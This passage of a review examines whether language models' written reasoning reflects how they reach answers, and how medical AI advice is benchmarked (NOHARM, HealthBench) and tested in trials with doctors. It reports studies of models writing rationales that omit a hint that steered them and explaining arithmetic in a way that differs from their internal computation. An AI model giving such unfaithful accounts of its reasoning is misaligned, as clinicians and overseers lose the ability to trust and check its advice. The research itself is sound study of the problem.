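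### Editing the reasoning itself

Xu and colleagues also altered the chains directly. They cut a chain short, deleted a step, changed a number or swapped two steps, then removed the answer and had the model continue from there. The median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero. They conclude that the chains do not drive the answers.

Accuracy can stay level while many individual answers change. Cutting the reasoning chain short changed between 11% and 53% of the answers for the seven models with usable results, so the gains and losses in correct answers must have largely cancelled out. The chains evidently had some influence. Where the answer did not change, the model may have solved the problem again from the question, which it still had.

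In a further test, nine of the open models answered without writing out a chain of reasoning. For the median model, the chain changed accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, and several models did clearly better without it. Small models apparently gain little from writing out their reasoning on exam questions like these, and there is little reason to expect their answers to depend on it.

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) used tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate work into the answer, so each edit to that work has one correct result. In one task, the model marks a chemistry student's work against a checklist and adds up the points. The researchers flipped an item on the checklist and asked for the total again. They tested twelve open models on four tasks, none of them medical. On three of the tasks, the share of cases in which the original answer matched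 the model's own work was 18 to 23 percentage points higher than the share in which the new answer also matched the edited work. Having a separate program do the final calculation removed most of this gap.

Decision aids may have the same weakness. A doctor might correct one line of a rationale, such as a wrong blood pressure, and expect the recommendation to change accordingly. These results suggest that it may not, and that correcting the patient's record and running the case again would be safer.

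### The dispute over chain of thought as explanation

These experiments belong to a wider argument about whether a chain of thought explains a model's answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that it does only if other evidence confirms that the model worked that way. In their view, the steps of a faithful explanation must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the explanation must include all the important causes, and its logic must be sound.

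Barez and colleagues give the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. When asked how it had done this, the model wrote that it had added the digits and carried the one, as children learn to do at school. Researchers who traced its internal activity found that it had partly relied on something like a memorised table of approximate sums. Barez and colleagues think such mismatches are likely to persist, because a language model does many calculations in parallel and a text can describe only one line of thought at a time.

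They also point out that a model may have several routes to the same answer, so that when researchers block one, another takes over. They count a step as causally irrelevant if removing it leaves the answer unchanged for this reason. That seems too strict, because the model may have used the blocked route even though another was available. A low causal density is hard to interpret for the same reason.

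Medicine is one of the fields that worries them most. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, with extra checks for high-stakes fields. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 relied on the chain as a true account of the model's reasoning. (The first version of their argument, *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), had counted 16 of 42.)

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint experiments confuse an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A short text cannot include every influence on an answer, and leaving one out does not make the rest false. They tested this on general-knowledge questions, mostly with small open models, using hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". In the small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought that led to the hinted answer did not mention the hint.

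Zaman and Srivastava then generated many chains for each question. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the model could report the hint but often left it out for lack of space. However, a model that mentions the hint at random in only 13% of its chains would reach the same figure, because the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. A doctor normally reads only one rationale. With two less conspicuous kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference in the small models.

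Their best evidence comes from moving chains from one prompt to another. They took chains that the model had written with the hint present but that never mentioned it, and placed them after the original question, without the hint. The hinted answer became more likely than it was with the model's ordinary chain, so the moved chains carried some of the hint's influence. This result held for all three small models with the professor hint, but not for every model and type of hint.

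Something similar could happen in the aneurysm case. The doctor's "?aneurysm" might lead the model to write about the low blood pressure, and what it wrote might then lead to the diagnosis. The written reasoning about blood pressure would be a real cause of the advice, but the doctor would still not know that their own guess had steered that reasoning.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that hint experiments can overstate unfaithfulness, and do not expect a chain to describe every internal calculation. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains are faithful. They disagree mainly about what to call a chain that omits an important cause of the answer. For a doctor, the omission matters more than the name, because a rationale that leaves out what changed the answer does not reflect what determined it, even if everything it does mention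 played a part.

Whether the written reasoning drives the answer may also depend on how hard the task is. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), the research organisation METR asked whether chains contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice, and its experiments suggest that they might. METR thinks of a chain as a scratchpad, which helps most when a task requires memory or planning. A model has little need for a scratchpad on an exam question it can answer directly, but it may need one to follow a patient through years of hospital records. Its chain might then be a better guide to its answer. This remains a guess, because Jiang and colleagues found no deletion test that used free-text answers or long records.

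### An argument that a doctor can still check

An unfaithful rationale can still be a good argument. Barez and colleagues give an example that they attribute to defenders of chain of thought. A model gets a diagnosis by copying similar cases from its training data and then justifies it with textbook medicine. The justification does not describe how the model reached the diagnosis, but a doctor can use it to check whether the diagnosis is right.

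In the aneurysm case, the doctor can check the rationale without knowing how the model arrived at its advice, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how anyone discovered it. The doctor can measure the blood pressure again, ask the man about his smoking, and consider whether a kidney stone would make him faint. Xu and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call a chain of reasoning "decorative" if it does not drive the answer, but note that it may still help the reader.

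Checking a rationale works less well when the rationale is selective. In the hint experiment, GPT-5 and Gemini wrote justifications for wrong answers about patients they had usually diagnosed correctly without the hint. Every fact in such a justification can be true, so the doctor has to find the mistake by looking for evidence it leaves out, which takes more knowledge and time than checking the facts it contains.

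A doctor also can't tell from a correct argument how the aid will assess the next patient. After reading several good rationales about low blood pressure, a doctor could conclude that the aid is good at noticing it, when the aid was only following the doctors' guesses.

The same doctor may also mistake the aid's repetition of the doctor's own guess for a second opinion. A doctor who suspects an aneurysm and then reads a persuasive case for one will naturally feel more certain. If the guess produced the advice, the aid's agreement is not additional evidence, although any valid points in its argument still count. The doctor can avoid this by leaving the guess out of the note.

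## Measuring harm in the recommendations themselves: the NOHARM benchmark

A patient's outcome depends mostly on which advice the doctor follows, however well the aid explained it. The NOHARM benchmark therefore leaves out the rationale and grades each recommended action by how much harm a mistake could do. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues introduced it in *First, do NOHARM* in December 2025, with tests of 31 models. They have since revised it, with new tests in May and June 2026.

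### How physicians built the key

The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist with a question about a patient. Physicians narrowed 16,399 of these exchanges to 149 candidates and anonymised them. Specialists then reviewed the candidates, and any one specialist could reject a case. The benchmark uses 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, including cardiology, dermatology and neurology. The current version adds 1,000 altered variants, which test how robust a system's advice is to changes in the case.

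Real doctors could not answer these questions on their own, and most of the questions have some of the gaps and unresolved details of a real message. However, the reviewers added missing details or made other small changes in 61% of cases.

The team also needed a list of things a doctor might do for each patient. Eight language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposed 17,278 good and bad actions. Merging the duplicates left 4,249, or about 42 per case. Each is as specific as a named blood test or a drug with its dose and duration.

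Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action from 1 to 9 without seeing each other's ratings. A rating of 7, 8 or 9 means the patient needs the action, and leaving it out is a mild, moderate or severe error of omission. A rating of 3, 2 or 1 means the action does more harm than good, and recommending it is a mild, moderate or severe error of commission. Ratings from 4 to 6 mark actions of uncertain value.

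For actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the three ratings were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. When the physicians differed about severity, the 2025 version used the milder level, so omitting an action rated 9, 9 and 8 counted as moderate.

### Scoring an invented plan

Suppose a family doctor asks about a 66-year-old smoker with slightly high blood pressure and a urinary infection. A scan for a kidney stone happened to show an aortic aneurysm 5.2 cm wide, which is causing him no symptoms. The three physicians agree on every rating.

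| Possible action | Rating | In the aid's plan? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the scan within six months | 9 | No | Severe error of omission |
| Tell him to call an ambulance if he has sudden pain | 8 | No | Moderate error of omission |
| Help him stop smoking | 8 | Yes | No error |
| Start a statin | 7 | Yes | No error |
| Treat his blood pressure | 7 | Yes | No error |
| Order a CT scan of his chest | 5 | Yes | Uncertain |
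| Prescribe ciprofloxacin for the infection | 2 | Yes | Moderate error of commission |

(Ciprofloxacin belongs to a group of antibiotics that may make an aneurysm more likely to tear.)

The plan contains three of the five actions the man needs, or 60%. The current version of NOHARM gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. With those weights, the five actions are worth 42 points and the three in the plan are worth 10, or 24%. MedThink-Bench and MedR-Bench do not weight errors by severity.

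The benchmark's main score, a severity-weighted F1, balances this kind of coverage against how much of the plan's advice was appropriate. A simpler measure is the share of cases with at least one severe error. The invented case would count towards it because of the missing scan, however good the rest of the plan's advice was. Jiang and colleagues designed their safety flag to work the same way, and it also covers advice that sends a patient for urgent care too late.

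Wu and colleagues chose the weights on statistical grounds. They looked for a range where small changes in the weights hardly altered the ranking of the systems, and took the lowest weights that met their standard of stability. This makes the ranking less sensitive to the exact weights, but it is not evidence that a severe harm is three times as bad as a moderate one.

Because the plans are free text, several model judges check whether each one contains each action, according to ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, the guide for developers who want to submit a system to the public ranking. The judges don't have to rate the harm of a mistake, because the physicians have already done so.

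That division of labour seems wise. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) left the assessment of harm to models as well. Five small models scored 2,849 answers to medical questions for seven kinds of harm, such as misinformation, loss of privacy and needless cost. Gemma 3 27B's scores for social harm were about twice the jury's average, while Qwen 2.5 Coder's scores for misinformation were 0.4 times the average. Taking the median of the five reduces the influence of any one model, but the result is still a compromise among different standards of harm.

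### What the plans got wrong

The current results cover 20 general language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. The share of cases with a severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, depending on the system. A program that only ever recommended reassurance would have made a severe error in 37% of cases. The worst system was safer than doing nothing, but it still made severe errors two-thirds as often.

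In the 2025 version, the best system made a severe error in about 9% of cases, the worst in 22%, and the do-nothing program in 29%. That program gives the same advice in both versions, so the rise in its error rate from 29% to 37% must come from a change in the cases or the scoring. The best result improved even though the benchmark apparently became harsher, at least on omissions, which suggests that the best systems have improved. But the two versions tested different systems, so their results can't be used to calculate a rate of improvement.

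More than 80% of the severe errors in the current version were omissions. The typical dangerous plan leaves out a test or a follow-up appointment, as the invented one does, and contains nothing that would alarm a reader. Omissions made up a larger share of severe errors in the weaker systems than in the stronger ones.

Part of that 80% comes from the design of the benchmark. In the 2025 version, omissions made up 77% of the models' severe errors, but they also made up 64% of the severe errors made by a program that recommended actions at random. The answer key seems to contain more opportunities for a severe omission than for a severe commission. This would not account for the models' whole share, but theirs was only 13 percentage points higher than the random program's.

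Jiang and colleagues report the same tendency outside medicine, where long responses fail more often by leaving things out than by making things up.

A cautious model can therefore be dangerous. The 2025 version measured restraint, defined as the share of a plan's advice that was clearly appropriate rather than uncertain. Safety was highest at intermediate levels of restraint. OpenAI's models tended to be the most restrained, and when Wu and colleagues changed the prompt to make GPT-5 less restrained, its advice became safer. The same change made Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose restraint was already low, less safe.

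NOHARM seems less open than the management key in the *Science* study to the criticism that a model can score well by listing everything. Across the models in 2025, the average number of actions per plan ranged from 5 to 14 and did not correlate significantly with the number of harmful errors. In the current version, correcting for length barely changed the ranking of systems when the prompt asked for about 200 words.

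### Clinical tools against general models

The clinical tools did better than the general models in the current version and were also more robust to the altered variants. Their makers have publicised this widely. Phull (2026), in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*, reports that Doximity's tool beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, but gives no scores. AMBOSS advertises first place for its tool, LiSA. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference among the four clinical tools they compared, so first place among them means little.

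Another comparison had the opposite result. Researchers at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that the general models did better, including on 100 questions from physicians, where graders scored the answers for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity.

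The two studies used different questions and marking schemes, and probably different tools, so both results could be right. The prompt could also explain some of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues found that general models needed instructions on how to write a plan to perform at their best, whereas the clinical tools did not. The companies that make those tools have presumably already included such instructions. The tools' lead on NOHARM may therefore come as much from the instructions as from looking up sources. Separating the two effects would require running one model with the same instructions, with and without access to the sources.

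### When a second model reviews the plan

If models usually err by omitting an action, a second model might add it. Wu and colleagues tested this by instructing a second model to revise the first model's plan and reduce harm. Some configurations added a third model.

In the 2025 results, the five best teams of three models scored 8 points higher for safety than the five best single models. The top team overall used Llama 4 Scout first, then Gemini 2.5 Pro, then LiSA. Llama 4 Scout was weak on some measures when used alone.

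But Wu and colleagues tested many more teams than single models, so the best five teams had a better chance of including exceptional scores. A strong model that reviews a weak one's plan can also replace that plan with its own, in which case the improvement comes from using the strong model.

The current version has a fairer comparison, which holds the last model and the team size constant and tests whether that model does better reviewing another model's plan or its own. Reviewing another model's plan was better by 2.6 percentage points on average, but the choice of last model made a larger difference. A hospital would therefore gain more from choosing a strong final reviewer than from assembling a varied team, though it could do both.

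The reviewer's instructions probably matter too. In the invented plan, a reviewer told to look only for dangerous advice would remove the ciprofloxacin, reducing harm by 8 points. A reviewer told to look for omissions could add the scan and the warning about sudden pain, reducing harm by 32 points.

### Does reasoning ability lower harm?

No clean test exists of how reasoning effort affects severe errors. The obvious experiment is to run one model on the NOHARM cases at low and high effort and compare the number of severe errors, but Wu and colleagues do not report one. It would not be expensive. ARISE estimates that a full run of a large model costs $125 to $400, though more at high effort.

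The 2025 version has a weaker comparison, between models with and without reasoning. Wu and colleagues used a regression to estimate how reasoning, size and age were each related to the scores, with the other two held constant. Reasoning models scored about 6 points higher for restraint, but they were not significantly safer and their plans were not significantly more complete.

The results for individual models are just as mixed. The reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the five models with the fewest severe errors. The two with the most severe errors were o4-mini, also a reasoning model, and GPT-4o mini, a non-reasoning model.

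This doesn't show that reasoning has no effect, because a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected with only 31 systems. The regression also didn't account for which company made each model. Several of the reasoning models came from OpenAI, whose models generally tended towards restraint, so the apparent effect of reasoning on restraint may come from OpenAI's training.

Correlations with other benchmarks offer some support for the idea that more capable models are safer. Safety correlated with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions (0.61), and LMArena, where people vote for the response they prefer (0.64). Squaring these correlations shows that each benchmark accounts for roughly 40% of the variation in safety between models. Safety had no significant correlation with MedQA or with the general ability tests ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam. None of the outside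 benchmarks predicted whether a plan was complete.

A science test measures the combined effect of a model's size, training data and reasoning, so even the correlation with GPQA is weak evidence of what reasoning adds.

Evidence from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, has the same problem. In a 2025 chart, OpenAI reports scores of 32.0 for GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, 41.8 for the early reasoning model o1, and 59.8 for the later reasoning model o3. The gain from o1 to o3 is almost twice the gain from GPT-4o to o1, even though o1 and o3 both reason. Changes other than the introduction of reasoning evidently mattered a great deal between o1 and o3, and similar changes could explain some of the gap between GPT-4o and o1.

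More recently, however, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, the fast model that free users get, performs about as well on the company's hardest health tests as its "Thinking" models, which reason at length. OpenAI had worked with physicians to improve its models' health responses, so targeted training may have made up for the lack of extended reasoning, or reasoning may add little in this kind of conversation. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations because the models differ in more than how long they reason.

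Mehandru and colleagues ran the best-controlled experiments, using emergency cases, and found that turning reasoning on helped neither of the two models. But they measured diagnosis, and reasoning could lead a model to recommend more of the tests a patient needs without improving how it ranks diseases.

Writing a good explanation is different from reasoning before an answer, and the evidence that it indicates safety is no stronger. o1-preview wrote near-perfect notes but had no significant lead on cannot-miss diagnoses. NOHARM cannot add to that evidence because it does not grade the reasons a model gives. Its cases would be well suited to a study that grades the rationales accompanying the plans, then checks whether plans with better rationales contain fewer severe errors.

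More capable models currently seem to give somewhat safer advice. It is unknown whether a given model's advice becomes safer when the model reasons for longer, so a hospital should not pay for the extra reasoning on the assumption that it improves safety.

### Do models miss the most important things?

*A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026), the study of 184 criteria mentioned earlier, used weights differently. Clinicians wrote an ideal response to each of its five scenarios, then broke the responses into criteria weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). A second clinician reviewed each answer key. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all since superseded, then responded to the scenarios.

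| Weight | Criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trivial) | 10 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27% | 34% | 45% |
| 4 | 21 | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| 5 (critical) | 108 | 32% | 32% | 42% |

Ismail and colleagues call this an inversion of clinical priority, in which models satisfy the trivial criteria and fail the critical ones. The table supports only half of that claim. Models did about as well on the critical criteria as on those with weights of 3 and 4, so they were not worse at the more important clinical points. The contrast depends on the ten trivial criteria, and the study's separate results for style and following instructions suggest that those criteria were easy because they concerned presentation. The finding is still useful, because a neat, well-organised response can be missing most of its clinical content,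 but it is poor evidence that models disproportionately omit essential steps.

The scores were also low partly because the team kept only scenarios on which the three models averaged below 60%. The range of 32% to 42% is therefore not an estimate of how models do on ordinary patients. One scenario, about a woman with severe asthma, a twin pregnancy and pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy), accounted for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that every model failed. Without it, the share of critical criteria that no model met falls from 51% to 31%, and Claude's success rate on critical criteria rises to between 57% and 64%.

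The central criterion in that scenario was that asthma is only a relative contraindication to labetalol, a standard drug for the condition, meaning that doctors should weigh the drug's benefits against the risk to her breathing. The models described labetalol as contraindicated and so failed. Given how severe her asthma was, their answer seems defensible, and counting it as a critical safety failure seems harsh.

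Other failures are harder to excuse. In a scenario about a patient admitted with heart failure, a blood marker of strain on the heart had fallen from 1,240 to 680, evidence that excess fluid was no longer the problem. All three models kept to the admission diagnosis. In another scenario, which closely resembles the case of the man with the leaking aneurysm, the patient is in a district hospital with no vascular surgeon, and the doctors have to decide whether to transfer him. If his heart stopped on the way, he would have almost no chance of survival, but none of the models stated clearly that the team should not attempt resuscitation in that case.

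Model judges matched the experts' marks on 93% to 95% of the criteria. Since the experts passed about 38% of the criteria, chance agreement would be around 53%, and kappa would be between about 0.85 and 0.89. Agreement was this high partly because the expert reviewed a criterion again whenever at least two of the three judges disagreed with the expert's mark, and could then change it.

### What HealthBench grades

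HealthBench grades the whole response in a health conversation. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 realistic conversations. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and whether the model followed instructions. Each criterion has its own weight, which can be negative for harmful content. A model judge checks which criteria a response meets.

A HealthBench score therefore measures general quality, and harm is one of several factors that affect it. In the invented aneurysm case, a response might lose 8 points for recommending ciprofloxacin but gain 10 for a clear explanation and sensible questions about the patient's smoking. NOHARM counts severe errors, and strengths elsewhere in a response do not reduce that count.

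OpenAI has since added HealthBench Professional, for conversations with clinicians. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* lists the scores from OpenAI's paper, including 48.1 for GPT-5.4, 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 43.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product built on GPT-5.4, scored 59.0, so instructions and tools made far more difference than the choice among the three models. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 after an adjustment for length, according to LLM Reference, which warns against comparing this figure with the scores Anthropic publishes for its own models. All these models have newer successors.

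According to the paper's abstract, which Wizwand reproduces, OpenAI deliberately chose conversations that were difficult for its recent models, and in about a third of them physicians were trying to make the model fail. A score of 60 therefore does not mean that 40% of the advice was bad. The selection may also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage against other companies' models.

LLM Reference reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33.1 on HealthBench Hard, the most difficult part of the original benchmark, or 31.1 before the adjustment for length. The much older o3 scored 31.6 in OpenAI's 2025 chart. A year of development probably brought some improvement. The similar scores may be partly due to shorter responses, which have room to meet fewer criteria, and to changes in how OpenAI runs the test.

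OpenAI also asked physicians to compare its models' responses with those written by other physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The raters preferred GPT-5.5 Instant's responses and found that they missed warning signs or needed referrals less often. OpenAI designed and reported this comparison of its own product, but the results suggest that physicians also make omissions and that a model's omissions should be compared with theirs.

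### How far to trust the harm counts

NOHARM's grader counts an action as omitted if the plan only implies it. If the invented plan had ended with "follow the usual guidelines for an aneurysm of this size", a vascular specialist would understand that to include a repeat scan, but the grader would record a severe omission. This is reasonable when the reader is a family doctor who asked because they did not know the guidelines, but the grader will also penalize some plans whose brevity would do no harm.

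Doctors probably suffer from this rule more than models do, because they write less. In the 2025 version, ten internists answered 30 of the cases without AI. The best model scored 9.7 points higher than they did for safety, and the weakest scored 19.2 points lower. Some of the best model's lead may come from writing down what the internists took for granted. (The current version also includes a randomised study of doctors working with a model, which a later section covers.)

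The grader probably undercounts unusual mistakes. It can only count actions on the list, so it would miss a dangerous recommendation that none of the eight models had proposed and nobody had rated. Because it counts every missing action on the list but only some harmful additions, it may exaggerate how far omissions outnumber commissions.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings also reflect the habits of specialists at academic medical centres. These doctors can expect specialised test results within days. A rural doctor whose patient lives four hours from a scanner may sensibly skip such a test, but that would count as an omission under the answer key. The physicians rated only medical harm, so a plan loses little credit for including expensive tests of doubtful value.

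All the cases are outpatient questions, slightly puzzling but rarely urgent, so they provide little evidence about how models handle emergencies like the leaking aneurysm. The 1,000 variants do not widen the range of patients because they come from the same 100 cases. A severe error rate of 2.9% corresponds to about three of those cases, so the ranking of the best systems could depend on a handful of patients.

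Finally, the harm is potential, because nobody followed these plans. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about most of the studies in which models match or outperform doctors. In practice, a doctor reviews the plan before it reaches the patient and may correct it. That doctor has a fair chance of noticing the ciprofloxacin because it is written in the plan, but would notice the missing scan only if they already knew the man needed one.

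## What doctors do with a model's advice and explanation: randomised trials

The current version of the NOHARM paper includes a randomised study in which doctors wrote the plans. Wu and colleagues recruited 101 fully qualified US generalists and gave each six of the benchmark's cases, which produced 606 plans. Each doctor wrote two plans without AI, two with a chat window connected to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource, including commercial AI tools. GPT-5.4 was the strongest model on the team's prompt at the time, but newer models have replaced it.

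The team scored these plans the same way as the models' plans, weighting each error by its severity. Physicians did significantly better in both AI conditions than without AI. The paper calls the gains "modest" but shows the average scores only in a chart, without exact numbers. Physicians with AI still scored lower than many AI systems working alone.

One reason is that many physicians hardly used the AI. The chat analysis covers 222 cases from 72 of the 101 physicians, who sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. The gap was larger when Wu and colleagues compared physicians who had used AI with those who had not. But that comparison is not randomised, and physicians who take the trouble to consult a chatbot may also write more careful plans. Among physicians who used the chat, those who sent more messages did not score better.

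Wu and colleagues found that even these physicians often left out of their plans appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had recommended in the chat. They also calculated how each physician would have scored by adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plan. The merged plans scored higher than GPT-5.4's advice alone, so the physicians must have contributed useful actions that the model had missed.

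Suppose GPT-5.4's advice to a family doctor is to repeat the scan of the man with the 5.2 cm aneurysm within six months, and the doctor's plan does not mention a repeat scan. The score is the same whether the doctor disagreed with the advice, forgot it, or thought the scan too obvious to write down.

The study also can't show what the model's explanations contributed. Physicians in the AI conditions could get both advice and reasons from the chat, and no group received the same advice without the reasons. A doctor who added the scan may have been convinced by the argument for it, or may have copied the scan from a list. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a trial that keeps the advice the same and varies the explanation.

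### Doctors with a model and the model alone

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier trial that found a similar shortfall with a much older model, GPT-4. In late 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 50 physicians, about half of them still in training, to work with GPT-4 or with conventional resources only. The physicians had an hour for up to six cases, the same landmark cases that were later used to test o1-preview in the *Science* study.

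Goh and colleagues wanted to grade the doctors' reasoning as well as their diagnoses, so they adapted structured reflection, a method from medical education in which the doctor fills in a grid.

| Part of the grid | Points |
|---|---|
| Three possible diagnoses | 1 for each plausible one |
| Findings that support each diagnosis | 0–2 for each diagnosis |
| Findings that oppose each diagnosis | 0–2 for each diagnosis |
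| Final diagnosis | 2 for the best answer, 1 for a plausible one |
| Next steps, such as tests | 0–2 |

Findings account for 12 of the 19 possible points. For the man with sudden pain in his side, a doctor might list a leaking aneurysm, a kidney stone and a pulled muscle. His earlier stone is a finding in favour of a kidney stone, and his low blood pressure is a finding against it. Doctors could earn the points for findings even when their diagnosis was wrong.

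A doctor who completed this grid perfectly but chose the kidney stone as the final diagnosis would lose only one point, scoring 95%, if the graders considered a stone plausible. Like R-IDEA, the scale mostly measures how well someone sets out the evidence. It differs in giving equal credit for evidence for and against a diagnosis, and in having graders check whether the findings are correct.

The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so GPT-4 might have lowered their scores slightly or raised them moderately. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

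All 22 physicians with surviving transcripts had used GPT-4, so non-use does not explain this result. But Goh and colleagues had spent several rounds refining the prompt used when GPT-4 worked alone, whereas the physicians wrote their own prompts, so many of them may never have seen an answer that would score 92%. The NOHARM study is more informative on this point because it compares each physician's plan with the advice GPT-5.4 gave that physician. The grid in Goh and colleagues' trial may also have favoured GPT-4, because an empty box earns no points and doctors working under a time limit are more likely to leave one empty.

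A later trial about managing patients' care, which used the same five vignettes as the *Science* study, had better results. BIDMC's *Better Together* (2025) reports that physicians with the chatbot scored significantly higher than those with conventional resources. They also spent nearly two minutes longer on each case, which may account for some of the improvement. Graders saw a potential for mild-to-moderate harm in 3.7% of the chatbot group's responses and 5.3% of the other group's. The potential for severe harm was nearly identical in the two groups.

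The rheumatology trial of Prof. Valmed, published in August 2026, found no gain in accuracy over standard search tools. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), 82 physicians at seven hospitals diagnosed difficult cases before and after consulting either Prof. Valmed or standard search tools. The share of correct first-choice diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with Prof. Valmed and from 23.3% to 35.0% with the standard tools. The groups did not differ significantly in diagnostic reasoning either.

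The physicians with Prof. Valmed were as accurate as the others but took 94 seconds per case instead of 206. That saves time in a busy clinic, though Yesil Science considers it dangerous because doctors reach equally fallible answers faster and feel better supported. More worryingly, the researchers saw signs of over-reliance, which could do harm if the tool made errors that a search would have avoided.

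Other trials have changed how doctors and models work together. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) started from the idea that the physicians in the GPT-4 trial lacked experience with prompts, and tested a custom version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on the diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested a voice-based assistant that makes suggestions while the doctor is still questioning the patient, and also reports a sign of over-reliance. These trials vary when and how doctors receive advice, so they don't show what an explanation adds to it.

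### Two hypotheses about explanations

An explanation might help a doctor catch the model's errors. *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* argued in 2024 that a readable rationale lets physicians judge whether an answer is likely to be correct. Much the same idea underlies the FDA's exemption for software that lets professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations.

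Alternatively, an explanation might make errors more persuasive and so worsen automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, suggests that fluent, assured prose may convey more confidence than the advice deserves. None of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

The two hypotheses make different predictions about how often doctors will follow advice with an explanation, compared with the same advice alone.

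| | If explanations expose errors | If explanations persuade |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right | As often, or more often | More often |
| The model is wrong | Less often | More often |

Only the cases in which the model is wrong can clearly show whether an explanation helps doctors judge the advice or just persuades them to follow it. Average accuracy can be misleading, because persuasion alone will raise it if the model is usually right.

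Suppose a model is right in 80 cases out of 100, and doctors who see only its answer follow it 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Assume for simplicity that a doctor who rejects right advice is always wrong and one who rejects wrong advice is always right. The doctors get 64 cases right by following the model and 4 by rejecting it, a total of 68. If adding an explanation makes them follow both right and wrong advice 90% of the time, they get 72 right by following and 2 by rejecting, a total of 74. Their accuracy rises by six percentage points, even though they catch only 2 of the model's errors instead of 4.

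### A short answer, a list or a step-by-step explanation

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a trial that varied the model's explanation. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from the NEJM Image Challenge, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from options.

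The team randomly assigned the doctors to four groups. One group had no AI advice. The other three saw text that GPT-4, now long superseded, had generated in advance. One saw a short answer, another saw a ranked list of five diagnoses with a brief justification for each, and the last saw a single diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation. The short answer averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step explanation, and sometimes contained a very brief explanation or a paraphrase of the case.

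| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice (95% interval) | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five | 65% for the top diagnosis | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

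(Where there is a range, the two figures are for correct and incorrect explanations. "Followed" means that the radiologist gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, or as the top of its list.)

The step-by-step group did best, beating the short-answer group by a statistically significant 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning "helps physicians to identify and correct potential errors".

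Their figures for wrong advice support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed wrong advice 30.4% of the time with a step-by-step explanation and between 25.0% and 30.6% with a short answer. The step-by-step figure should have been lower if explanations exposed errors and higher if they made errors persuasive. It fell within the short-answer range, but this is weak evidence against either hypothesis because GPT-4 was wrong in only four step-by-step cases and five short-answer cases.

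The lead over the short answer must have come from something else. GPT-4 was more accurate when prompted to reason step by step, diagnosing 16 of 20 cases correctly instead of 15, and that extra case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. Radiologists also followed correct advice somewhat more often when it came with the longer explanation, which is consistent with both hypotheses.

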